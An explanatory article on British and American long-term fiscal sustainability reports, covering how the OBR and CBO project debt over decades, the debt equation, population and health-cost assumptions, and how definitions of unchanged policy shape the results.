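# Long-term fiscal sustainability and fiscal risk reports as a way of monitoring slow-building risk

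## What long-term fiscal reports are and who writes them

A long-term fiscal report is an official publication that projects a country's public finances several decades ahead, using stated assumptions about population, economic growth and policy, to assess whether the government could keep taxing and spending as it does now. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) writes the report in Britain, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) writes it in the United States. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the European Union also publish such reports. All of them cover pressures, above all an ageing population, that add little to the budget in any one year but a great deal over fifty years.

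### Deficit, debt and national income

A government runs a deficit in any year when it spends more than it raises, and it borrows the difference. Its debt is the past borrowing it has not yet repaid. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, the CBO (2026) put US federal spending for 2026 at 23.3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year) and revenue at 17.5 per cent, leaving a deficit of 5.8 per cent, or $1.9 trillion.

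Part of government spending is interest on old debt, which a government cannot cut as it might cut a programme. Economists therefore also track the primary balance, which is revenue minus spending excluding debt interest. The American primary deficit is 2.6 per cent of GDP in 2026, and the CBO projects that it will shrink to 2.1 per cent by 2036. It projects that the full deficit will nevertheless grow to 6.7 per cent, because interest will rise from about 3.2 to about 4.6 per cent of GDP.

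Britain's usual measure of debt is net debt, which is what the public sector owes minus its liquid financial assets (those it could sell quickly). The British government's current fiscal rules are based on a broader measure, public sector net financial liabilities, which also subtracts illiquid financial assets. The two measures follow much the same path over fifty years, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), because the OBR expects little future borrowing to be spent on financial assets. The CBO's headline figure is debt held by the public, which is what the federal government owes to lenders outside its own accounts.

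Both bodies divide debt by GDP because a debt is heavy or light in relation to the income from which the debtor pays it. American debt now stands at 101 per cent of GDP, close to the record of 106 per cent set in 1946, although in dollars the 1946 debt was a small fraction of today's. Growth in GDP shrinks the ratio, interest raises it, and the primary balance pushes it either way. As an approximation:

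change in debt ratio = debt ratio × (interest rate − growth rate of GDP) − primary balance

where all the terms are in cash, with no correction for inflation. The OBR's forecast for the next few years has an average interest rate of 5.0 per cent on government bonds and average GDP growth of 3.5 per cent. With debt at 95 per cent of GDP, the first term comes to about 1.4 per cent of GDP a year, and the government must run a primary surplus of that size merely to stand still. This agrees with the OBR's own judgement that the planned surplus of 1.5 per cent in 2030-31 would hold debt broadly stable. For the decades after that the OBR assumes 4.3 per cent interest and 3.7 per cent growth, and the surplus needed for the same debt falls to about 0.6 per cent. Small changes in two assumed rates thus make a large difference to what counts as a safe budget.

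### When debt is unsustainable

The OBR calls the public finances unsustainable when net debt is set to rise indefinitely as a share of GDP, because interest on that debt would then take an ever larger share of national income. The test depends on the direction of debt rather than its level, so a country with debt at 40 per cent of GDP and rising indefinitely can fail a test that a country with debt steady at 100 per cent passes.

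The OBR describes its test as consistent with the framework of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which considers debt sustainable when the primary balance needed at least to stabilise it is "economically and politically feasible", both in the baseline and under realistic shocks. The OBR's test is a simple calculation on a projected path of debt, but the IMF's also requires a judgement about how much austerity voters and parliaments will accept, which is harder to put in an official table.

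The OBR gives three reasons to worry about a rising debt ratio. First, interest takes a growing share of resources. Second, high debt and deficits leave a government less room to borrow when a pandemic or a banking crisis strikes, and such shocks seem to have become more common this century. Third, the combination can crowd out other economic activity and end in a fiscal crisis. The OBR does not claim to know the level of debt at which a crisis would come, but says that Britain has not reached it. It says the first harm has begun. Debt interest as a share of GDP is now more than twice what it was shortly before the pandemic. It cost £110 billion in 2025-26, more than anything except health and welfare.

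### Projections and forecasts

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, while a projection works out what would follow from certain assumptions, which its author may be quite sure will not hold. The OBR's 2026 report uses the OBR's five-year forecast up to 2030-31, then projects to 2075-76 using scenarios in which policy stays broadly as it is. In nearly all of these scenarios, debt ends up rising without limit. The OBR writes that no country could stay on such a path and that future governments would almost certainly act first, so the scenarios "should not be seen as forecasts". They show how much pressure the public finances face and how large a correction will be needed.

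The distinction affects how one can check the work. The CBO compares its budget projections for each year with the actual outcome and publishes the results. Nobody can check a fifty-year projection this way, partly because the wait is so long and partly because a government that heeds the warning prevents the projected outcome. The first five years can be checked, and the British record there gives some reason for caution. Successive forecasts since the end of the pandemic showed debt stabilising or falling within a few years, which has not yet happened. Each long-term projection starts from the end point of such a forecast, so it inherits any optimism in that forecast.

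### The OBR and its reports

The OBR and the CBO are independent fiscal institutions, which are publicly funded bodies that produce or check official budget figures without taking instructions from ministers on their conclusions. Before such bodies existed, publishing a gloomy projection meant that a finance ministry was criticising its own minister's policy, and the ministry could choose not to publish it.

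The British government set up the OBR in 2010. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 then made it the OBR's main duty "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances", and the OBR lays its long-term report before Parliament under section 8 of that Act. The OBR is more independent in its judgements than in its information. For the 2026 edition, it drew on officials in many departments and was in contact with the Treasury throughout. It sent the Treasury its main conclusions on 1 July and the final text on 3 July, four days before publication. The members of its Budget Responsibility Committee take responsibility for every judgement and state that no minister, adviser or official pressed them to change any.

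From 2011 the OBR published *Fiscal sustainability reports*, which projected the public finances over fifty years and tested how much the projections changed under different assumptions about population and growth. In 2017 it added *Fiscal risks reports*, which covered risks to the public finances, from recessions to specific liabilities. The two series alternated until 2021. In January 2022 Parliament approved a new version of the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which sets out the government's fiscal rules and the OBR's remit. The new version in effect gave the OBR more freedom to choose what its annual report contains. Since July 2022 the OBR has published a single annual *Fiscal risks and sustainability* report, to which the Treasury must publish a reply.

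The OBR reports every year but still publishes long-term projections only every second year. In the years between, it examines particular risks. Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2023) covered ill health among people of working age, gas prices and the cost of government debt, and updated a register of some fifty other risks. The 2025 edition examined the public sector's balance sheet. The July 2026 edition is the first since 2018 to deal only with long-term sustainability, the subject of the OBR's main statutory duty. The OBR links that choice to a House of Lords committee, which had urged it to keep trying to generate more interest in the report, and to a 2025 external review, which called for a broader assessment of sustainability.

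### The CBO and the missing text of 2026

Congress created the CBO in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to strengthen its own role in budget matters. The office is nonpartisan and works for Congress, mostly on legislation. In 2025 it published 779 cost estimates for bills, compared with 102 reports and other analytical products (CBO, 2026). Its long-term projections cover thirty years and assume that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. The law requires the CBO to produce an annual ten-year outlook and a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. The CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the thirty-year report as an annual release but mentions no legal requirement for it.

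The CBO updated its long-term projections in March 2025 and published scenarios for different economic and budgetary conditions in May. That year's written *Long-Term Budget Outlook* also had a visual summary, according to the CBO's annual report on transparency (CBO, 2026). In 2026 the office released the figures without the text. Its list of work published between January and March includes "the data for CBO's long-term budget outlook" but no written outlook (CBO, 2026). The recurring reports in preparation at the end of March included long-term projections for Social Security, the federal pension scheme, but no written outlook. The CBO gives no reason in that document. It also published 263 cost estimates in the same three months, which may be relevant, but any link is a guess.

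The figures came out on 25 February, and the next day the CBO reposted its file of long-term projections with updated values. Other organisations then explained the numbers. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office’s February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026) summarised them as a list of headlines. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), led with debt at 175 per cent of GDP in 2056. It also cautioned that the CBO had finished the data before the Supreme Court ruled that tariffs under an emergency-powers law were illegal, which matters for the revenue projections. Both organisations argue for lower deficits, though their summaries may be fair. The CBO did publish a separate update on tariffs, but members of Congress had no single official account of what the thirty-year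 numbers mean.

### Other countries

The table sets the British and American reports beside four others.

| Place | Report and author | Horizon | Frequency | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | *Fiscal risks and sustainability*, OBR | 50 years | Annual, with long-term projections every second year | Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 |
| United States | *Long-Term Budget Outlook*, CBO | 30 years | Annual (data only in February 2026) | The 1974 Act created the CBO |
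| Australia | *Intergenerational Report*, the Treasury, released by the Treasurer | 40 years | At least every five years | Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998 |
| New Zealand | Statement on the long-term fiscal position, the Treasury | At least 40 years | At least every four years | Public Finance Act 1989 |
| Canada | *Fiscal Sustainability Report*, Parliamentary Budget Officer | 75 years | Most years | General mandate under the Parliament of Canada Act |
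| European Union | *Ageing Report*, European Commission and the member states' Economic Policy Committee | To 2070 in the 2024 edition | Every three years | Mandate from the EU's finance ministers |

In Australia and New Zealand, the law sets a deadline and a minimum horizon for the report, which makes it hard to skip, but the finance ministry writes it. New Zealand's Act partly makes up for this lack of independence by requiring the Treasury to use its own best professional judgement. In Canada, an independent author writes the report, but no law sets a timetable for it.

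### Slow, foreseeable and unwelcome

Most of what these reports contain could have been predicted long ago, and much of it was. Ageing is the clearest case. On the official population projection that the OBR uses, the median age in Britain rises from 40 in 2025 to 49 in 2075, so half the people in that future population are already alive. The number of people above the state pension age for every hundred younger adults has stayed at around 30 since the 1970s, and it is projected to rise above 40 over the next fifty years. The size of the total population is much less certain. The OBR's figure for 2074 fell by about 10 million between its 2024 and 2026 reports, largely because the statisticians had assumed less migration, but the population grows older in both versions.

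Ageing costs governments money because people of working age pay in more than they take out, while children and the old on average take out more. Health spending also rises because productivity in health care grows more slowly than in the rest of the economy, so the cost of the same care rises faster than national income. In the OBR's baseline scenario, health spending rises from 8 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 13 per cent in 2075-76. Without the extra cost pressure, it reaches only about 9 per cent. Most of the rise, which people commonly put down to ageing, therefore depends on an assumption about costs. That assumption is well supported, since such pressures have appeared in most developed economies over many decades, but it is more open to change than the birth dates of people already alive.

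Some tax bases are shrinking because of laws that also set roughly when the revenue will be lost. Britain has legislated for net zero emissions by 2050, and drivers of electric cars pay no fuel duty. The OBR projects that receipts exposed to the transition will fall from 1.6 to 0.5 per cent of GDP, with fuel duty falling to zero and a new duty on electric vehicles making up about a quarter of that loss. A ban on tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 removes a further 0.2 per cent of GDP in receipts.

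Remedies such as slower growth in pensions, tighter health budgets or a new charge on motorists are unpopular because they would hurt identifiable people within one parliament, while much of the benefit would go to future taxpayers who are now children. The pressures also arrive sooner than a fifty-year chart suggests. In 2023 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expected state pension spending in 2027-28 to be £23 billion a year higher, in that year's money, than at the start of the decade, and forgone fuel duty to reach £13 billion a year by 2030. The British government now plans to improve the primary balance by 2.9 per cent of GDP by 2030-31, which would produce the largest primary surplus since 2000-01. Successive governments have had similar plans, but the OBR records that economic shocks and the governments' own later decisions delayed them.

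## How a fifty-year projection is built

A fifty-year projection extends the end point of a short forecast using a small number of assumptions. For its July 2026 report, the OBR started with its five-year forecast and multiplied the expected number of people at each age by the tax they pay and the public money they receive. It then projected GDP from the size of the workforce and its productivity, let health care costs grow faster than other costs, and added interest on the resulting debt. Readers can reproduce most of the last stage in a spreadsheet, and doing so shows how heavily the result depends on the gap between interest rates and growth.

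### The starting year and the population

The projection starts from 2030-31, the last year of the OBR's March 2026 forecast. In that year net debt is 95 per cent of GDP, receipts other than interest are 41.3 per cent and primary spending is 39.8 per cent, which leaves the planned primary surplus of 1.5 per cent. The surplus affects every later year because the OBR assumes that the economy then runs at its trend rate and that policy stays the same. Departments have day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29 and capital budgets only up to 2029-30. For the years after that, the OBR uses overall totals supplied by the government, which past governments have tended to raise when dividing them among departments.

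The population figures come from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). The ONS starts with the number of people at each age, applies assumed death rates, birth rates and net migration to get the next year's numbers, and repeats this for each later year. In its main projection, women have about 1.4 children each throughout, life expectancy rises from about 81½ to 86½ years by 2075, and 230,000 more people arrive than leave each year from 2031. Deaths exceed births in every year from 2026, so migration accounts for all the growth. The population peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s and then falls to about 71½ million. The OBR calls the migration figure highly uncertain, because migration has swung widely in recent years and often depends on policy.

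### Tax and spending at each age

An age profile gives the average tax that people pay, or the average public spending that they receive, at each age. The OBR estimates these amounts for 2030-31 and then calculates, for each item and each later year:

total = sum over all ages of (amount per person at that age × number of people of that age)

The projection raises the amounts per person in line with average earnings, so most items would stay roughly constant as a share of GDP if the population did not age. The total therefore changes because the mix of ages changes.

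Education makes up nearly half of what the state spends on people aged 10 to 19. Health spending per person is fairly flat until the mid-50s and then climbs steeply, while spending on adult social care (help with daily living for older and disabled people) rises sharply after 80. The state pension makes up about 40 per cent of public spending on people aged 70 and over. Income tax payments peak at around age 45, and payments of VAT, the main British sales tax, peak in the mid-50s. Payments of National Insurance, a levy on earnings, drop almost to zero at the state pension age.

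Inheritance tax is the simplest illustration of the method. Most of the tax falls on the estates of people who die at 80 or over, and the share of the population in that age group rises from 5 per cent in 2025 to 12 per cent in 2075. That change alone raises projected inheritance tax receipts from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of GDP. The OBR then adds as much as 0.2 per cent of GDP for the large housing wealth of people born between 1946 and 1964.

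Education spending, by contrast, falls from 4.3 to 3.4 per cent of GDP because fewer births mean fewer pupils. Income tax and National Insurance together stay close to 18½ per cent, because a larger share of workers at their peak-earning ages roughly makes up for a larger share of pensioners.

### Workforce and productivity

To project GDP, the OBR first estimates how many hours people will work. It follows each generation and projects the share who have or want a job at each age. Among people aged 65 to 69, it expects that share to rise from just below 30 per cent in 2025 to nearly 45 per cent two decades later, partly because the state pension age goes up. This keeps the overall share near 64 per cent until 2055, after which the growing number of people over 75 pulls it down to about 61 per cent by 2075. The OBR holds unemployment at just over 4 per cent and average hours at around 32 a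 week. Average workforce growth over the whole period rounds to zero, so almost all economic growth has to come from output per hour.

For that, the OBR uses a standard formula from the theory of economic growth:

Y = A × K<sub>M</sub><sup>α</sup> × K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup> × L<sup>1−α−β</sup>

Y is output, K<sub>M</sub> is capital owned by private firms, K<sub>G</sub> is capital owned by government, and L is hours worked. A is total factor productivity, the efficiency with which the economy combines capital and labour. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. The exponent on labour is about two-thirds, so 1 per cent more hours raises output by about two-thirds of 1 per cent if nothing else changes. The exponent on government capital is one-tenth, and the exponent on private capital is set so that the three add up to one.

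Capital grows roughly in step with output in this model, so long-run growth depends largely on the growth of A, which the OBR sets by assumption. It rises from 0.8 per cent a year to 1 per cent over about a decade, as the drag from Brexit fades and artificial intelligence adds a little. Extra capital per hour worked adds about half a percentage point. Growth in output per hour therefore rises from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent a year and averages 1.4 per cent. Real GDP growth averages 1.5 per cent, and inflation of 2.2 per cent brings nominal growth (growth in cash terms) to 3.7 per cent.

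Whether the 1.4 per cent assumption is reasonable depends on which period it is compared with. Output per hour in Britain grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1975 to 2007 and by 0.4 per cent a year from 2009 to 2025, and the assumption is almost exactly halfway between the two. The OBR argues that the causes of the slowdown will last longer than it once thought but not for ever, a judgement that can't be confirmed or ruled out from past growth.

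### Extra cost growth in health care

Health is the only large service whose costs the OBR assumes would grow faster than the economy even without ageing. In its baseline scenario, health spending grows by 2.5 per cent a year after inflation. The changing age mix contributes 0.4 percentage points. Rising incomes contribute 1.2 points, because international evidence suggests that demand for health care rises by about 0.8 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. Other cost pressures contribute the remaining percentage point.

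In previous work, the OBR attributed about three-quarters of these other pressures to the Baumol effect. As described earlier, health care costs rise because productivity in the sector grows slowly, while hospitals must still roughly match pay rises in industries where it grows fast. A slow rise in chronic illness adds 0.15 points, and new treatments may explain some of the remainder.

Over 45 years, the one-point difference between annual growth in health spending and annual growth in GDP multiplies health's share of the economy by about 1.55, from 8.4 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to around 13 per cent in 2075-76.

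The result also depends on how healthy people are in their added years. The OBR assumes they spend half of those years in good health. If they spent all of them in poor health and chronic illness spread twice as fast, health spending would reach 15 per cent of GDP, and with the opposite assumptions it would reach 12 per cent. The evidence is mixed. The ONS measure of healthy life expectancy, which relies partly on people's own reports of their health, has stayed flat and then fallen since 2012-14, while census answers about health have improved.

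### What the baseline shows

Combining these parts, the OBR projects that primary spending will rise from 39.8 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 48.6 per cent in 2075-76. Health adds 5.1 points, and the state pension adds 3.6 as it rises from 5.0 to 8.6 per cent of GDP. About a third of the pension increase comes from the "triple lock", which raises the pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent. Defence adds 0.8 points and adult social care 0.6. Education spending falls by 0.9 points, and smaller items roughly cancel out.

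Receipts stay close to 41 per cent of GDP throughout. Ageing adds just over 1 per cent of GDP to them, mostly through inheritance tax and VAT, and the loss of fuel duty and other taxes on emissions removes about the same amount. Spending therefore accounts for nearly all of the deterioration. The primary surplus disappears by 2034-35, and by 2075-76 the primary deficit is 7.3 per cent of GDP.

### The debt equation

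The previous section gave an approximate rule for how debt changes from one year to the next. The exact version is:

debt ratio this year = debt ratio last year × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + nominal growth rate) − primary balance

The OBR assumes that interest will eventually run about half a percentage point above growth. It bases this on the gap between the real yield on gilts (British government bonds) that mature between 2040 and 2065, which is about 2 per cent, and its own projection of real growth, which is just under 1½ per cent. This is at the top of the normal historical range. Outside the world wars, the gap has averaged between zero and half a point over the long run, although in single periods it has been as wide as ten points in either direction. The average rates quoted earlier for the whole projection, 4.3 per cent interest and 3.7 per cent growth, make the fraction in the equation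 1.043/1.037, or 1.0058.

In a first calculation, the primary balance moves in a straight line from a surplus of 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to a deficit of 7 per cent in 2075-76. Debt falls at first. In 2031-32 the surplus is 1.3 per cent, so debt is 95 × 1.0058 − 1.3, or 94.2 per cent of GDP. In the last year, the equation adds 7 points for the primary deficit and about 1.5 points for interest in excess of growth, and debt ends at about 260 per cent of GDP. If the primary budget had balanced every year, debt would have grown from 95 to only 123 per cent of GDP. The other 136 points or so come from primary deficits and the interest on them.

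The OBR's figure is 300 per cent. Rounding the final deficit explains a small part of the difference, since using 7.3 per cent instead of 7 gives 267 per cent. The shape of the path makes little difference to the result. Using the OBR's actual primary balances, with straight lines between the years in its summary table, gives 266 per cent. The table below compares that calculation with the OBR's debt figures and includes a version with a larger annual factor of 1.010, equivalent to interest about one percentage point above growth.

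| Year | Primary balance, OBR (% of GDP) | Net debt, OBR (% of GDP) | Debt with a factor of 1.0058 | Debt with a factor of 1.010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030-31 | 1.5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 2035-36 | −0.4 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| 2045-46 | −1.2 | 117 | 110 | 117 |
| 2055-56 | −3.0 | 154 | 139 | 152 |
| 2065-66 | −5.1 | 215 | 190 | 211 |
| 2075-76 | −7.3 | 300 | 266 | 299 |

The OBR's projected debt rises as if the interest rate were a full percentage point above growth, though its published averages differ by only 0.6 points. The use of averages does not explain the discrepancy. The interest rate in the OBR's model starts at about 5½ per cent and settles at about 4 per cent from the late 2050s, while nominal growth slows from about 4 to about 3½ per cent. The gap is therefore widest in the early years, before most of the borrowing has happened, so a calculation that followed the year-by-year rates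 would give slightly less debt than one that used the averages throughout.

A more likely cause is student lending. The deficit includes only the part of each loan that the government expects never to recover, and it counts interest as income before anyone has paid it. The government still has to raise the full amount in cash, and because student loans are not liquid assets, all of it adds to net debt. The OBR expects student loans to push up net debt for about ten years after the forecast ends. The effect appears in the first five years of the table, where borrowing and growth of 3.7 per cent should together leave debt at about 94 per cent of GDP, but the OBR projects 98.

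The annual equation also leaves out interest on money borrowed during the year. Total borrowing reaches 19.5 per cent of GDP by 2075-76, and half a year's interest on that is about 0.4 per cent of GDP. Over 45 years the omitted interest adds up to about nine points of debt. Rounding may explain much of the rest, because a change of 0.1 points in the gap between interest and growth moves the final debt ratio by about eight points. All these additions then accrue interest themselves.

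By the end of the period, net interest reaches 12.2 per cent of GDP, up from 3.1 per cent in 2030-31. That increase accounts for just over half of the rise in total borrowing.

### The American projection

The CBO builds its baseline from current law. The 2026 edition uses laws in place on 14 January 2026 and an economic forecast that reflects developments up to 3 December 2025. On that basis, federal debt held by the public rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036. In the long-term data, as reported by the CRFB, it reaches 129 per cent in 2040 and 175 per cent in 2056.

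The pressures are similar to the British ones but smaller. Between 2025 and 2056, federal spending on the major health programmes rises by 2.1 per cent of GDP and on Social Security by 0.8 per cent, while other non-interest spending falls by 1.8 per cent. Interest rises by 3.7 per cent of GDP, more than any of these. Revenue also rises, from 17.2 to 18.8 per cent of GDP, because some temporary tax cuts expire and, as incomes grow faster than prices, more income falls into higher tax bands. The OBR assumes that tax thresholds rise with earnings, which keeps its projected receipts flat. The two offices define unchanged policy differently, and this has a large effect on their projections.

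The primary deficit in the American projection stays at around 2 per cent of GDP for thirty years. The CRFB correctly attributes the worsening total deficit to interest, which reaches 6.9 per cent of GDP in 2056, out of a total deficit of 9.1 per cent. But primary deficits cause most of the rise in the debt ratio, because growth in GDP offsets much of the interest. Thirty years of primary deficits at about 2.1 per cent add some 63 points to the 2026 ratio, which would bring it to 164 per cent. The remaining 11 points or so of the projected rise come from interest outpacing growth. Balancing the primary budget would therefore prevent most of the rise.

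That conclusion holds only while the interest rate stays close to the growth rate. In the American projection, the average interest rate on federal debt passes the nominal growth rate by 2031 and the gap keeps widening, according to Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook*. The longer the projection runs, the more of the increase in debt comes from interest. In the British baseline, which starts with a wider gap and runs for longer, primary deficits alone would take debt from 95 to about 228 per cent of GDP, and interest and lending account for most of the remaining 72 points.

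### Where the method breaks

The OBR holds its age profiles fixed, assuming that a 60-year-old in 2070 will earn, pay and receive the same, relative to everyone else, as a 60-year-old in 2030-31. This may prove wrong if there are too few senior posts for a larger group of older workers to earn what older workers earn now, or if people who expect less help from the state in old age choose to work longer. Falling pupil numbers may also save less than projected, since a school that loses a few children from each class still needs the same number of teachers, and historical evidence suggests that school spending does not fall in proportion to pupil numbers.

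Social care in England is a clear case of age failing to predict spending. The number of people over 65 has grown since 2010, but fewer of them now receive publicly funded long-term care. Councils had less money and tightened their criteria, and the government froze the wealth limit above which people must pay for their own care. A projection that applied a 2010 age profile to the actual 2025 population would have shown an increase. The OBR attributes the difference to policy and has left its profile for older people unadjusted. That is defensible in a projection of unchanged policy, but it will overstate costs if councils keep rationing care in the same way.

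The profiles can also be old. Until the 2026 report, the OBR used mid-2000s versions of nearly all its major tax and spending profiles, although it updated the one for health in 2024. Every earlier projection therefore combined the future population with a pattern of tax and spending from before the financial crisis.

A second and more serious weakness is that interest rates in the baseline do not respond to debt. The OBR assumes the same rate whether debt is 95 or 300 per cent of GDP, although investors would almost certainly demand a higher rate at 300 per cent. To estimate the effect, the OBR used a separate model in which households of different ages decide how much to work and save, and the interest rate adjusts until savings match investment. In that model, debt on the baseline path raises interest rates by 2.2 percentage points by 2075-76, which widens the gap between the interest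 rate and the growth rate from 0.5 to 2.7 points. With debt at 300 per cent of GDP, the wider gap adds about 8 points to the debt ratio each year, compared with about 1.5 in the baseline.

In the same model, government borrowing also absorbs savings that would otherwise have funded private investment, and GDP per person is 14 per cent lower than it would be with stable debt. The baseline includes neither effect. The model is limited because it sets interest rates from domestic savings alone, although foreign investors hold a good part of Britain's debt. The OBR argues that a model with a fixed world interest rate would show no effect from British borrowing. The size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is hardly disputed, so the baseline probably understates how fast debt would rise in the later years if nobody acted.

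Growth also follows a single smooth path. The model has no recessions, and nothing else in it affects total factor productivity, so neither high taxes nor poor public services can slow growth. The OBR covers shocks and other rates of productivity growth in separate scenarios. Growth that is 0.1 points slower every year adds about eight points to the final ratio, the same amount as interest that is 0.1 points higher, before any effect on public spending.

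Such inputs can change quickly, as the American record shows. In March 2025, the CBO projected federal debt of 156 per cent of GDP in 2055. Less than a year later, it projected 172 per cent for the same year. Much of the change comes from the tax and spending law of 2025, which cut revenue by more than new tariffs raised it. Brookings adds that higher average interest rates, partly a result of the same policies, raised projected debt further. It also judges that, without major changes in policy, debt would become sustainable only if the inputs turned out quite favourably. The direction of the American projection is therefore much more certain than the final figure.

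## Assuming that policy never changes

The 2025 US tax law raised projected debt partly because the CBO's method had required it to leave the law out of the previous year's projection. A long-term fiscal report tests whether a government could continue its present policies. If forecasters included the tax rises and spending cuts they expect from later governments, debt would always level off eventually and no policy could fail the test. They would also have to guess who will win elections in the 2040s and whom the winners will tax. They therefore assume that today's policy continues, which requires them to decide what counts as today's policy.

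The personal allowance, the part of a British taxpayer's income that is free of income tax, shows why unchanged policy is hard to define. Governments have frozen it at £12,570 since 2021-22, and in 2030-31 it will equal about 29 per cent of average earnings. Leaving it unchanged after that could mean keeping the same number of pounds, the same purchasing power or the same share of earnings. If earnings grow by 3.7 per cent a year and consumer prices by 2 per cent, as the OBR assumes, the allowance in 2075-76 would be worth about 6, 14 or 29 per cent of average earnings respectively.

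### What the two offices hold constant

The OBR's baseline includes the British government's firm long-term commitments, such as the net zero target for 2050 and the plan to raise core defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Elsewhere, the OBR holds the structure of tax and spending in 2030-31 constant relative to GDP, so tax thresholds and most benefits rise with average earnings. The Charter for Budget Responsibility requires only that the OBR set out its assumptions transparently where the government has no long-term policy.

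Applying the rule requires considerable judgement. Under current law the state pension age rises to 68 between 2044 and 2046, but ministers intend to raise it between 2037 and 2039, and the OBR uses the ministers' dates. The government has promised the triple lock only until the end of this Parliament, but the OBR assumes it continues to 2075-76 because nobody has announced a firm alternative. For tax thresholds, the OBR follows neither the legal default of raising them with prices nor the recent practice of freezing them, because either course, continued for decades, would produce a very different tax system from today's.

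The historical record supports this reading better for benefits than for taxes. Spending on benefits other than the state pension stayed fairly flat between 1978-79 and 2018-19, averaging 6.0 per cent of GDP, and child benefit has broadly held its value against earnings since the 1980s. But the higher-rate threshold, above which income tax is charged at 40 per cent, has fallen steadily against earnings for 35 years.

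Relying on current law gives the CBO less discretion, but Congress often passes tax cuts with an end date, and a current-law baseline assumes they will expire on schedule. In March 2025 the CBO projected that revenue would rise to 19.3 per cent of GDP by 2055, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's March 2025 Long-term Budget Outlook* (2025). That projection assumed the 2017 tax cuts would expire at the end of 2025. Congress extended most of them, and the CBO's latest projection for 2056 is 18.8 per cent.

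The 2025 law also has temporary provisions, which the CBO assumes will lapse. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026) estimated that debt would reach 131 per cent of GDP in 2036, compared with 120 per cent in the CBO's baseline, if Congress extended them and revived some larger health insurance subsidies, and if the emergency tariffs were ruled illegal, as the Supreme Court has since done. Brookings' *The Fiscal Outlook* (2026) likewise notes that the necessary correction is larger when starting from current policy instead of current law.

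Current law doesn't determine how fast discretionary spending will grow, because Congress sets it through annual votes. Such spending was about a third of the federal total when the Congressional Research Service's *Projecting the Surplus* discussed the problem. The Coalition on Human Needs' *CBO Projects Ten Year, $5.6 Trillion Surplus* describes a ten-year projection in which the CBO let discretionary spending rise with inflation. In a growing economy, that assumption means a cut relative to GDP every year.

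The CBO's baseline also departs from current law in places. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Long-term budget outlook leaves no room for costly legislation* summarises a CBO projection that the trust fund that pays Social Security retirement benefits will run out in 2033, after which benefits would automatically fall by 24 per cent. Yet in the CBO's figures Social Security spending rises by 0.8 per cent of GDP between 2025 and 2056, which could not happen if benefits fell by a quarter. The baseline in effect assumes that Congress will prevent the cut, although it has not yet passed a law to do so.

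### How much the definition matters

The OBR tests its own choice by changing one assumption at a time. The table gives the result in the final year, 2075-76.

| Assumption | Change in receipts or spending (% of GDP) | Net debt (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 300 |
| State pension rises with earnings | spending 1.8 lower | about 260 |
| Other benefits rise with prices | spending 3.3 lower | about 210 |
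| No extra cost pressures in health | spending about 5 lower | about 190 |
| Personal tax thresholds rise with prices | receipts about 6 higher | about 150 |

The tax scenario has the largest effect. Earnings grow 1.7 percentage points a year faster than prices, so over 45 years thresholds that rise only with prices lose more than half their value relative to pay. The higher-rate threshold would fall from 117 to 56 per cent of average earnings. About a quarter of the income distribution is above it in the baseline, and about two-thirds would be by 2075-76. A full-time worker on the National Living Wage, Britain's statutory minimum, would start paying the higher rate in the late 2060s. The average rate of income tax would rise from 21 to 31 per cent.

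The halving of debt also assumes that nobody works less because of these taxes. The OBR roughly estimates that labour supply would fall by the equivalent of about 2 million people working average hours, though it scaled that figure up from a model built for short-term estimates. The scenario also assumes that pay grows faster than prices, but the two have risen at similar rates since about 2010. If that continued, the choice between pay and prices would hardly matter, but the weak growth behind it would damage the public finances in other ways.

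Raising the state pension in line with earnings alone would cut debt at the end of the projection by about a tenth. The OBR estimates that this would save 1.8 per cent of GDP by then, but it attributes only 1.2 points of the rise in pension spending to the triple lock and does not explain the difference. It assumes that the triple lock raises pensions 0.56 percentage points a year faster than earnings. Compounded over 45 years, that extra growth adds about 1.9 per cent of GDP to final spending, which fits the larger figure.

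The two price-linked scenarios matter most in combination, because together they come close to current British law. With the gap between interest and growth rates fixed, their effects on debt can be added together. Raising both tax thresholds and benefits with prices would bring final debt down to about 60 per cent of GDP, with a primary surplus of around 2 per cent, so debt would be falling. On a literal reading of the law, then, Britain would pass the OBR's test of sustainability, at least before counting the resulting loss of work and increase in poverty. The OBR models the two changes separately and warns that both would transform the systems they apply to, which is a good reason to keep them out of the baseline. But its verdict on Britain depends on the definition of unchanged policy more than the phrase "almost all scenarios" suggests.

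The American result depends less on the choice of rule, because the United States fails the test under both the CBO's rule and the OBR's. If the CBO held revenue at its 2026 share of GDP, as the OBR's rule would broadly require, the shortfall from its current revenue projection would grow to 1.3 per cent of GDP by 2056. Debt would then be roughly 20 percentage points of GDP higher, before counting the extra interest.

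### A path that no government would follow

The OBR rules out the debt path in its own baseline, but says the scenarios are still useful as a measure of the pressure on the public finances.

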